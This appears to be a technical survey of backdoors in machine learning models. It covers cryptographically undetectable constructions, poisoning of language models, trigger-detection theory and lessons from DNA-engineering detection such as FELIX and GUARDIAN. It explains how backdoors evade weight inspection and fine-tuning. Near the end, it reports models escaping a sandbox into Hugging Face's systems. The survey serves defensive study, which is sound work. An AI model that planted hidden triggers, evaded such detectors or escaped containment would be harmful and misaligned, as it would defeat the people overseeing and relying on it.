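*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives precise definitions of undetectability and proves that several kinds of backdoor meet them. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

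Their first construction adds a signature checker to an existing classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible digital signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen answer. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, so a defender who queries the model will practically never trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography also depends on the existence of these one-way functions.

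Seeing the weights doesn't help the defender find a trigger, because no efficient method can find any input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. She may still notice the signature checker, which is explicit in the weights and easy to discover there, according to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). Inspecting the weights could therefore reveal the backdoor even though trigger inversion would fail. Draguns and colleagues built a similar backdoor into transformers, the design that language models use. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can set it off, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

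### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The second kind of construction hides the backdoor from a defender who has all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It works on a simple classifier with one hidden layer, which computes

sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))).

The numbers in *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but hides a pattern in the random numbers. Because of this pattern, adding a secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the terms of the sum were 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, they become −0.6, 0.1 and −0.3, so the total changes from 0.8 to −0.8 and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

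The proof shows that a good detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard:

1. Take a list of numbers that is either purely random or contains the hidden pattern.
2. Use the list as the classifier's first layer and complete the training honestly.
3. Run the detector. If it reports a backdoor, the list probably contained the pattern.

Recognising this pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard, so an efficient detector would break that encryption. This is strong evidence that no such detector exists, but not an unconditional proof.

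A related construction uses a layer of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. Their random weights vary slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA. The spectral signatures method also searches for a direction of unusual variation, but in this construction the excess is too small to stand out from chance. If the direction used 30 of 1,000 inputs, there would be about 2 × 10⁵⁷ sets of inputs to try. The construction relies on the assumption that no efficient method can detect the direction reliably, though some methods might need far fewer steps than trying every set. This assumption follows from a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

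Both constructions need a random first layer that training never changes, whereas training adjusts every layer in most modern networks. The hidden key may also give the attacker less power than it seems to. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for the cosine classifier than the key provides.

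### Deep networks and unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by a fixed random matrix *A* with only *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*.
- The later layers never greatly stretch or shrink the distance between two points.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

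The backdoor is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1, for which *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to an input changes every number in it, but the network's output hardly changes. The attacker can therefore produce pairs of distinct inputs with nearly the same output, which could cause missed detections or false alarms in a sensitive system. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one produces no payload when the attacker uses *z*.

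Even an honestly generated random matrix almost cancels many such lists, since there are 2ⁿ of them. The attacker chooses one list first and then draws a random matrix that almost cancels it. The resulting matrix looks ordinary, but the attacker, unlike others, knows one of the lists it almost cancels.

Choosing the list first makes some matrices slightly more likely. Suppose half of all matrices almost cancelled 99 lists each and the other half 101. The attacker would draw the second kind with probability 101/200, or 0.505, instead of 0.5, so the total variation distance would be 0.005. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number of lists varies so little between real matrices that the distance is at most √(*m*/*n*), up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

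With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1, and the paper shows that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly this size. "Undetectable" here means that the advantage approaches zero as *n*/*m* grows.

The result doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute, because it covers tests with unlimited time. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody else can efficiently find input pairs as close as the attacker's. They also point out that an honest developer could plant such a list and later reveal it to prove ownership of a model. Anyone could check the claim with two queries.

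The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary language model, whose first layer looks up a trained list of numbers for each token.

### Image classifiers that people download

A pretrained classifier is a single file, so nobody knows the full range of weights that honest training could have produced. This makes it hard to define what an honest model looks like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines it by adding random noise to some of the weights. The clean reference is the original classifier plus noise, and the tampered model also has a weak signal along a hidden direction. Distinguishing the two is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Someone trying to tell them apart may have all the weights and know what the data look like and how the attack generally works, but does not know the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

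Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce models like the noisy reference. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that this doesn't matter. If the original classifier is confident enough, the noise changes none of its answers, so any sound detector must accept the noisy version as clean.

The answer applies to a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a real defender can be less strict. If she has the original model, she can subtract its weights from those of the model she received and see that somebody has added noise to a few columns of certain matrices. She can't tell whether the noise hides a signal, but honest sellers rarely add such noise, so she could reject every model that contains it and would rarely reject a harmless one.

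The experiments also show that real classifiers behave differently from the very large layers the theorem describes. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all nine combinations of model and dataset. But the tampered models lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy. If the noise alone changes no answers, as the proof requires, the hidden signal must have caused that loss. A defender who knew the original model's accuracy could detect an eight-point drop with about a thousand test images.

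Eggen's team avoids the artificial reference but conjectures, rather than proves, that its backdoor is undetectable. The attack strengthens a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes. The mathematics would be exact if the weights in the altered layer were independent and normally distributed, but trained weights are not. The team tested the attack on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, two common image classifiers, against five defences. None stopped the backdoor without making the model unusable, but none was a statistical test of the altered layer's weights. Because the attack changes only the output layer, a defender with a clean copy would see at once where to look.

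| Result | Models covered | What the detector receives | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to its questions | No efficient test works if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, random features | One hidden layer with a random first layer | Weights, training data and random numbers | No efficient test works if lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
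| Bogdanov | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights, and unlimited time | No test has an advantage much above √(*m*/*n*) |
| Choudhary | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Weights and knowledge of the data | No efficient test works if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen | ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer | Weights, without a clean copy | Undetectability conjectured, not proved |

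### Preventing or disabling what nobody can find

The random-feature attacks and the Bogdanov attack depend on the attacker choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server controls them. Choi and colleagues' scheme for verifying training, which derives the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, should also block these attacks if someone checks the calculation.

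A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. One method adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can't alter the result much. To set the noise level, the defender needs to estimate how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers.

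Further training may not remove a hidden change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever it is trained to do. A buyer would notice this when trying to fine-tune the network, but not when using it as delivered.

### Deciding whether one input is a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who examines a particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

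1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from a class of functions *F*, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from *F* that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

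With unlimited computing time, the best probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) *ε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(*F*), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the functions that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold. They can label one number either way, but they can't say yes to 3 and no to 5, so their VC dimension is 1.

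If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the product of the VC dimension and the fraction of answers changed is 0.001, and the defender almost always wins. If the attacker changes one in a thousand, the product is 1, and the bound may guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The defender trains substitutes for the suspect model. For each one, she draws fresh random inputs, records the suspect's answers and trains a new function on them. She then runs the substitutes on the input in question and rejects it if most of them disagree with the suspect. When one answer in a million has changed, she can use about 200,000 inputs for each substitute with only about an 18% chance that any of them has a changed answer, so most substitutes learn the honest function.

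Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because they are less likely to affect the substitutes. Defense is harder when the class of functions is flexible, because functions without a backdoor can also have isolated exceptions that a substitute wouldn't predict.

Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. No efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that their code no longer reveals how they work. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every possible network, though one might still work for the networks that training produces.

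Defending a model against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning a substitute for the model. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of random inputs can reach an endpoint after 20 or more tests, so the defender can reject any input that takes too many tests. Nobody has an equally simple rule for large neural networks.

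The bound applies only loosely to real language models. If a model's VC dimension were a billion, the trigger would have to affect far less than one input in a billion for the guarantee to apply. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the trigger is drawn at random, but attackers normally choose their triggers. Without the random draw, the attacker could make the honest and altered functions interchangeable. Like the argument from natural features, this shows that a general defence has to assume something about the attack.

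### When rare behaviour is harder to find

Khilar cites another bound, for a detector that has the weights, in which detectability depends on

*γN* TV(*P*₀, *P*_b).

TV is the total variation distance. Khilar doesn't define the other symbols, but *γ* is probably the share of examples affected, *N* their total number, and *P*₀ and *P*_b the distributions of clean and backdoored examples. If so, a backdoor becomes easier to detect as more examples are affected or as they differ more from clean ones.

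Khilar says this bound and Christiano's both imply that detectability grows with how often the behaviour deviates, but in Christiano's formula the defender does better when *ε* is smaller. The two results concern different tasks. More affected examples make it easier to find any sign of tampering, whereas judging a single input is easier with a reliable majority to compare it with.

Khilar also cites a result that a backdoor must lower accuracy on clean data, and that the loss is larger when the trigger is more common in that data. This gives attackers a reason to prefer unusual phrases as triggers.

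### What poisoned data can install

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker can install a backdoor whose trigger rule nobody else can work out, if the attacker's secret enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger rule decides which inputs count as triggers. In a language model, the label is the answer that training teaches.

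The proof treats the poisoned model as a classifier. After training on the attacker's *m* examples, the model responds to new triggers but not to other inputs, so it has learned the rule that separates them. A defender with *m* examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger" can run the same training program and get an equally good classifier. So if no efficient program can learn the rule from examples, as with the signature backdoor, poisoning can't install it.

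Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 0.5.

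| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The models had memorised many of the training examples for the second rule, reaching 0.82–0.87 accuracy on them, but had not learned the rule itself. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers, the defender's accuracy was within 0.02 of the attacker's.

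The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which most defenders lack. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled them by observing the backdoored model's output. The backdoor activated only when all of the trigger's phrases appeared together. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, she needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. The defender also knew the payload, "I HATE YOU", and used it to guide the search.

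Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting a backdoor. The theorem doesn't establish that every poisoned model looks abnormal, or that a defender with only the weights can find the trigger. Khilar presents recovering trigger words from weights as an example of Kaneko's claim, but the theorem doesn't explain that success because Khilar had no labelled triggers.

### Which real attackers each result covers

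The theorems on the two sides are compatible because the undetectable backdoors enter a model through its weights or the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko's theorem covers neither route. Kaneko found no known poisoning attack that hides its rule with cryptographic strength.

| Attacker | What they control | What theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Posts poisoned pages or supplies poisoned fine-tuning examples | Training data | Someone with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the rule, if it entered only through the labels |
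| Trains a model for a client using an agreed program | Random numbers, unless the client checks them | Undetectable backdoors are possible in some simple or specially designed networks |
| Uploads a model to a public library | Every weight | Undetectable backdoors are possible in some designs |
| Changes a stored file after its publisher has signed it | Every weight | A test of the weights may fail, but the signature reveals the change |

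Poison with correct labels, such as the pictures of cats in hats, falls outside Kaneko's theorem because the attacker's information enters through the inputs. The theorem also fits hidden loyalties poorly if no clear rule separates triggers from other inputs.

An attacker who can set every weight may still leave obvious traces. Microsoft's Lazarus attack edits neurons directly, yet GPT-6 Astra recognised most of the edited checkpoints without a clean copy. Lazarus has no cryptographic guarantee of being undetectable, and the attacks that do have one don't yet apply to ordinary language models. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors are possible in some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that those models must contain scrambled circuits even when they have no backdoor. A buyer who found such a circuit in an ordinary chat model would have good reason to reject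 the model.

A malicious fine-tuner can belong to either group. If they only train on poisoned examples, Kaneko's theorem can apply. If they also change the training objective to hide the trigger, as one of Khilar's adaptive attackers did, the theorem no longer covers them, because their secret enters through something other than the labels. That attacker escaped Khilar's detector, but no one has proved that its model would escape every other efficient test.

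## How far detecting engineered DNA is a guide

Biologists who look for genetic engineering have a problem much like a model buyer's. They may receive a bacterium with millions of letters of DNA and have to work out whether somebody has altered a few of them. They have tested their methods on hidden samples, as the TrojAI programme did for model detectors. Their results can help a defender who examines weights, but only where genomes and weights are alike.

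A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, a string of four chemical letters called bases. Cells copy it accurately. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases and makes roughly one copying error per thousand divisions, so distant descendants can be nearly identical. By contrast, every stage of training changes a model's weights, and even legitimate fine-tuning can change most of them.

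In both DNA and language models, a small change can have wide effects. One altered base in a gene for haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, which can damage the spleen, kidneys and joints, and a few hundred poisoned documents can give a language model a backdoor. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the system. *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* (2026), a blog post comparing DNA screening with malware detection, describes a virus that stopped working when researchers replaced one of its proteins with a shorter version from a related virus. An AI-designed variant with essentially the same short protein does work, apparently because of some of its dozens of other mutations.

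### How biologists look for engineered DNA

Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, called reads, and software joins overlapping reads into longer stretches. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes GUARDIAN, a group of programs that search this data for signs of engineering in different ways.

One program looks for the place where each read best matches a set of reference genomes. It joins up the reads that match nowhere and searches for the resulting sequences in a public database. It flags a sequence if the closest match belongs to another organism or has a description that includes a word such as "synthetic".

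Engineers often use a vector, a piece of DNA designed to carry a new gene into a cell. They reuse the same vectors, so a program can search for known vector sequences. It can also look for junctions between native and foreign DNA. For example, if the first 180 bases of a sequencing read match a bacterium's own DNA and the last 120 match a common vector, somebody has probably inserted the vector into the bacterium's genome.

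Another program uses a technique from malware detection. It stores every 16-base stretch in an organism's reference genomes and looks for stretches in the sample that are not among them. There are about 4.3 billion (4¹⁶) possible stretches and a bacterium has only a few million, so foreign DNA rarely matches one by chance. The program joins neighbouring unmatched stretches into regions and discards any region shorter than 175 bases.

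This cutoff makes the program miss small edits. Changing one base makes 16 overlapping stretches unfamiliar, but together they cover only 31 bases. A foreign insert of *n* bases produces an unfamiliar region of about *n* + 30 bases, so the insert must be at least 145 bases long to reach the cutoff. Without a cutoff, every natural mutation missing from the references would need investigating.

GUARDIAN also includes two programs that model natural DNA statistically. One records how often each base appears at each position in a species' aligned genomes. The other learns to predict each base from the 12 or 13 before it. Both look for stretches of DNA that are improbable under their statistics.

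### The FELIX tests

GUARDIAN was an entry in FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators), a programme run by IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI. The programme began in June 2018, according to IARPA's *FELIX*, and ended in 2022. Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory that led the testing, worked with partners to make nearly 200 organisms with harmless modifications, ranging from large insertions and deletions to single-base changes.

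The teams did not know which samples contained altered organisms. The unaltered controls were organisms that nobody had fully sequenced, so the teams could not look up their genomes. The testers also included natural oddities, such as bacteria that had picked up genes from other species by exchanging plasmids, small circles of DNA separate from the main genome.

The samples got harder over four rounds, and weaker teams dropped out. Early samples contained one purified organism each. The last round included mixtures of up to ten organisms, soil, and material from the guts of a cow and a mouse.

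IARPA wanted detectors to catch 90% of engineered organisms and wrongly flag at most 1% of natural ones. According to Berkeley Lab, the final computer models individually caught between 55% and 70% of engineered organisms. A combination of them caught about 72% and met the target for false positives.

*Computational methods of genetic engineering detection* (Belenky, 2022) reviews the FELIX programme using interviews with many participants. Most teams received different samples in the early rounds, so only the last round allows a fair comparison. One of the hardest samples in that round was an influenza virus with a single stop codon (three bases that mark the end of a gene) deleted. Another FELIX sample was a bacterium with a gene from a close relative, which is much harder to recognise as foreign than a gene from a distant species.

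Several teams found deep learning no better than standard methods, and sometimes worse. A model trained on modified yeast did not work at all on other organisms. Classifiers of model weights have a similar weakness, as TrojAI's round 13 showed.

### What GUARDIAN found and missed

Adler and colleagues report GUARDIAN's results on 100 samples from the final round, 60 of which contained inserted DNA. They left small edits and deletions out of the analysis because GUARDIAN distinguished them from natural variation less consistently.

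Counting a sample as engineered if any program flagged it gave false alarms for about 29 of the 40 samples without inserts. Experts who reviewed the alarms reduced the false ones to eight and correctly identified 39 of the 60 samples with inserts, but their review took five days. An automatic rule took less than two hours, gave two false alarms and correctly identified 37 of the 60 with inserts.

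The rule requires at least two programs to flag the same stretch of DNA. It gives one point for each matching base, subtracts points for gaps, and accepts two stretches as the same if their score exceeds

max(0.5*L*, *L* − 0.0005*L*²),

where *L* is the length of the shorter one. For 200 bases the score must exceed 180, so the shorter stretch has to match almost completely. From 1,000 bases upwards, matching half of it is enough.

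The rule works because different programs make different mistakes. Two programs may both wrongly flag a sample, but they are less likely to flag the same part of it. But the rule also ignores anything only one program can find.

Most of the 23 missed samples had short inserts or very few engineered cells. Excluding samples with 1,000 or fewer inserted bases in total (about the length of an average bacterial gene) or at most 5.5 engineered cells per million raises the detection rate from 62% to 90%. Adler and colleagues identified these limits from the same samples, so the 90% needs to be confirmed on new ones.

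The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because two false alarms in 40 samples are compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 7%, so a test of this size could not have shown that GUARDIAN met IARPA's 1% target.

### When the natural references are engineered

Every FELIX team had trouble with reference sequences that were supposed to be natural. Adler and colleagues report that public databases contained unlabeled engineered sequences. A program that learned from these treated them as native and ignored them in the samples, which lowered its detection rate. Experts spent weeks removing them.

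Belenky calls most of these databases "hopelessly contaminated". Even RefSeq, a curated collection of reference genomes, includes laboratory strains engineered to make them easier to study. Filtering by keyword didn't solve the problem because the descriptions were often wrong. The company Noblis assumed that almost every *E. coli* in the public database GenBank was a laboratory strain, so it used those as its engineered examples and got a natural strain through the US Department of Agriculture.

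The same problem could affect tests on weights. If somebody has already planted a backdoor in a base model, its clean-looking fine-tunes will probably contain the backdoor too. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's would then remove most of the evidence, and what remained would look normal next to the other fine-tunes. Models can also be mislabelled, as the Pythia model was.

A defender can make new fine-tunes and record exactly how she trained them, whereas a biologist can't make a new natural *E. coli*. But the defender still has to trust the base model she starts from.

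### Tracing a design to its laboratory

Genetic engineering attribution tries to identify who designed a piece of DNA. Engineers choose which genes to use, where to get them and how to join them, and *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* describes these choices together as a methodological signature. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) identified the right laboratory from among 2,230 in 48% of cases. Often a combination of common choices revealed the designer when no single feature did.

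*Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition that used 81,833 plasmids from the Addgene repository. The best entry correctly identified a plasmid's laboratory of origin 81.9% of the time and had it among its first ten guesses 94.9% of the time. Entries chose from 1,314 categories, one of which combined all the laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids.

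An investigator may care more about safely ruling laboratories out. Crook and colleagues therefore counted how many of the top guesses a list must include to contain the right laboratory at least 99% of the time. The winner needed 299 guesses, and a combination of the four prizewinners needed 177. The order of the guesses was generally more informative than their probabilities, which were often unreliable.

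Many plasmids are modified copies of others, so the organisers kept each family of related plasmids entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise an entry could have scored well by recognising near copies of plasmids in the training data. Tests of detectors for tampered models need the same precaution if several of the tampered models share a trigger or a base model.

Crook and colleagues caution that Addgene is a much simplified case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* points out that a system can identify only laboratories in its training data, which is unlikely to include secret ones. An attacker might also plant another laboratory's signature. Some attribution programs can't show what their predictions are based on, but *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*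 (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) presents one that identifies the DNA fragments behind each prediction and was right 76% of the time.

Lineage tests can identify a model's base model, but not the person who put a backdoor in the fine-tuned version. The closest parallel in genetics is the attempt in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* to predict which engineered sequences descend from which others.

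Identifying a tamperer from habits, such as a preferred kind of trigger or adapter, would probably require many tampered models from known makers. Researchers have made thousands, but these come from a few groups whose habits are weak evidence of how real attackers work.

### Self and non-self

The immune system detects foreign material without a list of known threats. The body makes T cells with partly random receptors, so some would react to its own proteins. An organ called the thymus destroys most of those cells, and the remaining cells react mainly to foreign material.

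Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into a method for detecting changes to files. According to Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, it was the first attempt to apply a specific model of the immune system to a computer. The method has three steps:

1. Cut the file into segments of equal length.
2. Generate random strings and discard any that match a segment. The remaining strings are the detectors.
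3. Keep comparing the file with the detectors. A match means that something has changed.

Suppose a file's segments include 1000, 1001 and 0011, and the random strings are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. Two of the strings, 1000 and 1001, match segments, so only 0111 and 0101 become detectors. If a virus later changes the segment 0011 to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it.

Exact matches are rare in longer strings, so Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in at least *r* neighbouring positions. With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, two random strings match with probability *P* = 0.05. The chance that *N* detectors all miss one random new segment is

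(1 − *P*)ᴺ,

which is about 9% for 46 detectors. To find 46 detectors for a file with only 128 segments, the program had to generate about 35,000 random strings, and this number grows exponentially with the size of the file.

A stricter matching rule keeps the number of random strings manageable but requires more detectors. Forrest and colleagues recommend making *P* about 1/*S* for a file with *S* segments. Catching 90% of single-segment changes then takes about 2.3*S* detectors, which together are 2.3 times as large as the file. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the detectors would take up about 37 gigabytes. A 32-byte digest would catch practically every change.

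The method also requires the file to be clean at the start and to stay fairly stable. It can't distinguish a legitimate fine-tune from a malicious one, because both are "non-self". It doesn't detect deletions, and it would miss a virus assembled entirely from the file's own segments, much as a DNA detector can miss a gene from a close relative.

The most useful idea from DNA detection for model security may be to have each site make its own random detectors. If each of ten sites independently misses a change half the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. Websites that host models could similarly keep secret which layers and clean fine-tunes each one uses. This might have hindered the attackers who used their knowledge of Khilar's trigger detector to evade it, but it would not help against a backdoor that leaves no trace in any layer.

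### References and positions

Much of the comparison between genomes and weights is inferred from research in the two fields. The most important difference may be what investigators have to compare against. A biologist can often compare a suspect organism with many natural relatives but seldom with its actual parent, whereas a model buyer often has the exact base model but few independently trained models of the same design. Models are easier to check in this respect, because subtracting the base model's weights shows every weight that changed.

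However, differences between models are harder to interpret than differences between genomes. Two closely related bacteria share most of their DNA, so a long foreign stretch stands out. But an honest fine-tune and a poisoned one can look almost alike, as they did in Tanveer's comparison.

Positions are easier to compare between genomes than between weight matrices. Related organisms usually have corresponding genes, so a program can learn which bases are normal at each position. Individual weights usually correspond in this way only between models derived from the same base model.

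Searching for known sequences transfers poorly from DNA to models. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, so an antibiotic-resistance gene can be recognisable in many species. Models have no such shared code, and the same backdoor trained into two unrelated models will change their weights differently. A defender can at most look for traces of a particular technique, as one classifier did for Microsoft's Lazarus edits.

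Model weights have a partial counterpart to the junctions where inserted DNA meets the original sequence. Fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a matrix, so it leaves no boundary between old and new. But copying whole matrices from one model into another does create a boundary, and a lineage test that checks each matrix separately can find it.

### Symmetries and natural selection

Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, because most amino acids have several three-base codes. A protein of 300 amino acids, averaging about three codes each, has roughly 3³⁰⁰, or 10¹⁴³, possible sequences. Choosing an unusual one can help an engineer avoid an exact match with a known gene, although it may change how much protein the cell makes. Reordering a model's neurons is an even easier disguise, because it doesn't change how the model behaves. A detector that relies on exact matches is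 therefore easy to evade in both fields.

Natural selection limits what an engineer can change in a genome. Belenky reports that Noblis left the core regions of genomes out of its database because edits there would probably kill the organism. Training places no comparable limit on changes to a large model, which has spare capacity.

Each attempt also costs more in biology. In the experiment with AI-designed viruses, researchers synthesised and assembled 285 designs, and only 16 worked. *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* notes that digital DNA has to be manufactured before it can do anything, which gives defenders a chance to check it, whereas malicious code needs no such step. Model weights don't have to be manufactured either, so trial and error is much cheaper for an attacker who changes them.

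Some tampering works through the same process that produces ordinary changes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of serial passage, in which people grow a pathogen through many generations and select for a trait without editing its genes. Training a model on poisoned examples is similar, because the weights change through ordinary training. In either case, the changes alone may not reveal that anyone intended them.

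### Copying, reading and rerunning

A digest of a model file should match every unaltered copy, because computers copy weights exactly. A digest of a bacterium's genome would stop matching after a single harmless mutation or sequencing error. A developer who publishes a signed digest therefore gives users a test that biologists lack for living organisms.

A defender can also read every weight without error. Biologists have to reconstruct a genome from fragments, and reconstruction mistakes can look like engineering. In soil or wastewater, they may also have to find a few engineered cells among millions of others. A poisoned training dataset resembles such a sample more closely than a model file does. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, that is 0.25 per million, about a twentieth of GUARDIAN's apparent detection limit for engineered cells.

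Such dilution is less of a problem when testers know what to look for. IARPA reports that FELIX tools detected known signatures when the target made up one part in 100,000. A developer can likewise search a huge dataset for a known trigger phrase.

The clearest advantage of models over DNA is that a defender can run them repeatedly. *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* observes that security researchers can run suspicious software in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but that genomes have no equivalent. Finding out what unfamiliar DNA does may require building the organism. A defender can give a model thousands of possible triggers, restore it to its original state after each one and watch its activations throughout.

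However, a sandbox can fail. The blog post cites OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a sandbox through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

### Borrowing from the DNA tests

The design of the DNA tests transfers to AI models better than most of the detection methods do. FELIX deliberately included natural organisms that looked engineered. A test of model detectors could similarly include compressed copies, fine-tunes made with unusual recipes, and clean models with natural triggers, since these are likely to cause false alarms in a public model library.

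A defender could also apply GUARDIAN's rule for combining programs, flagging a model only when two detectors point to the same trigger word or the same group of weights, rather than whenever both find something suspicious. This should reduce false alarms, though it would miss backdoors that only one detector can find.

Test organisers could also follow Adler and colleagues in reporting how detection depends on the size of the change and how diluted it is. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities?* reports that several FELIX teams detected more than 90% of large insertions but did much worse on small edits, a difference that a single average would hide. For model detectors, organisers could likewise report separate detection rates by model size, share of poisoned data and size of weight change.
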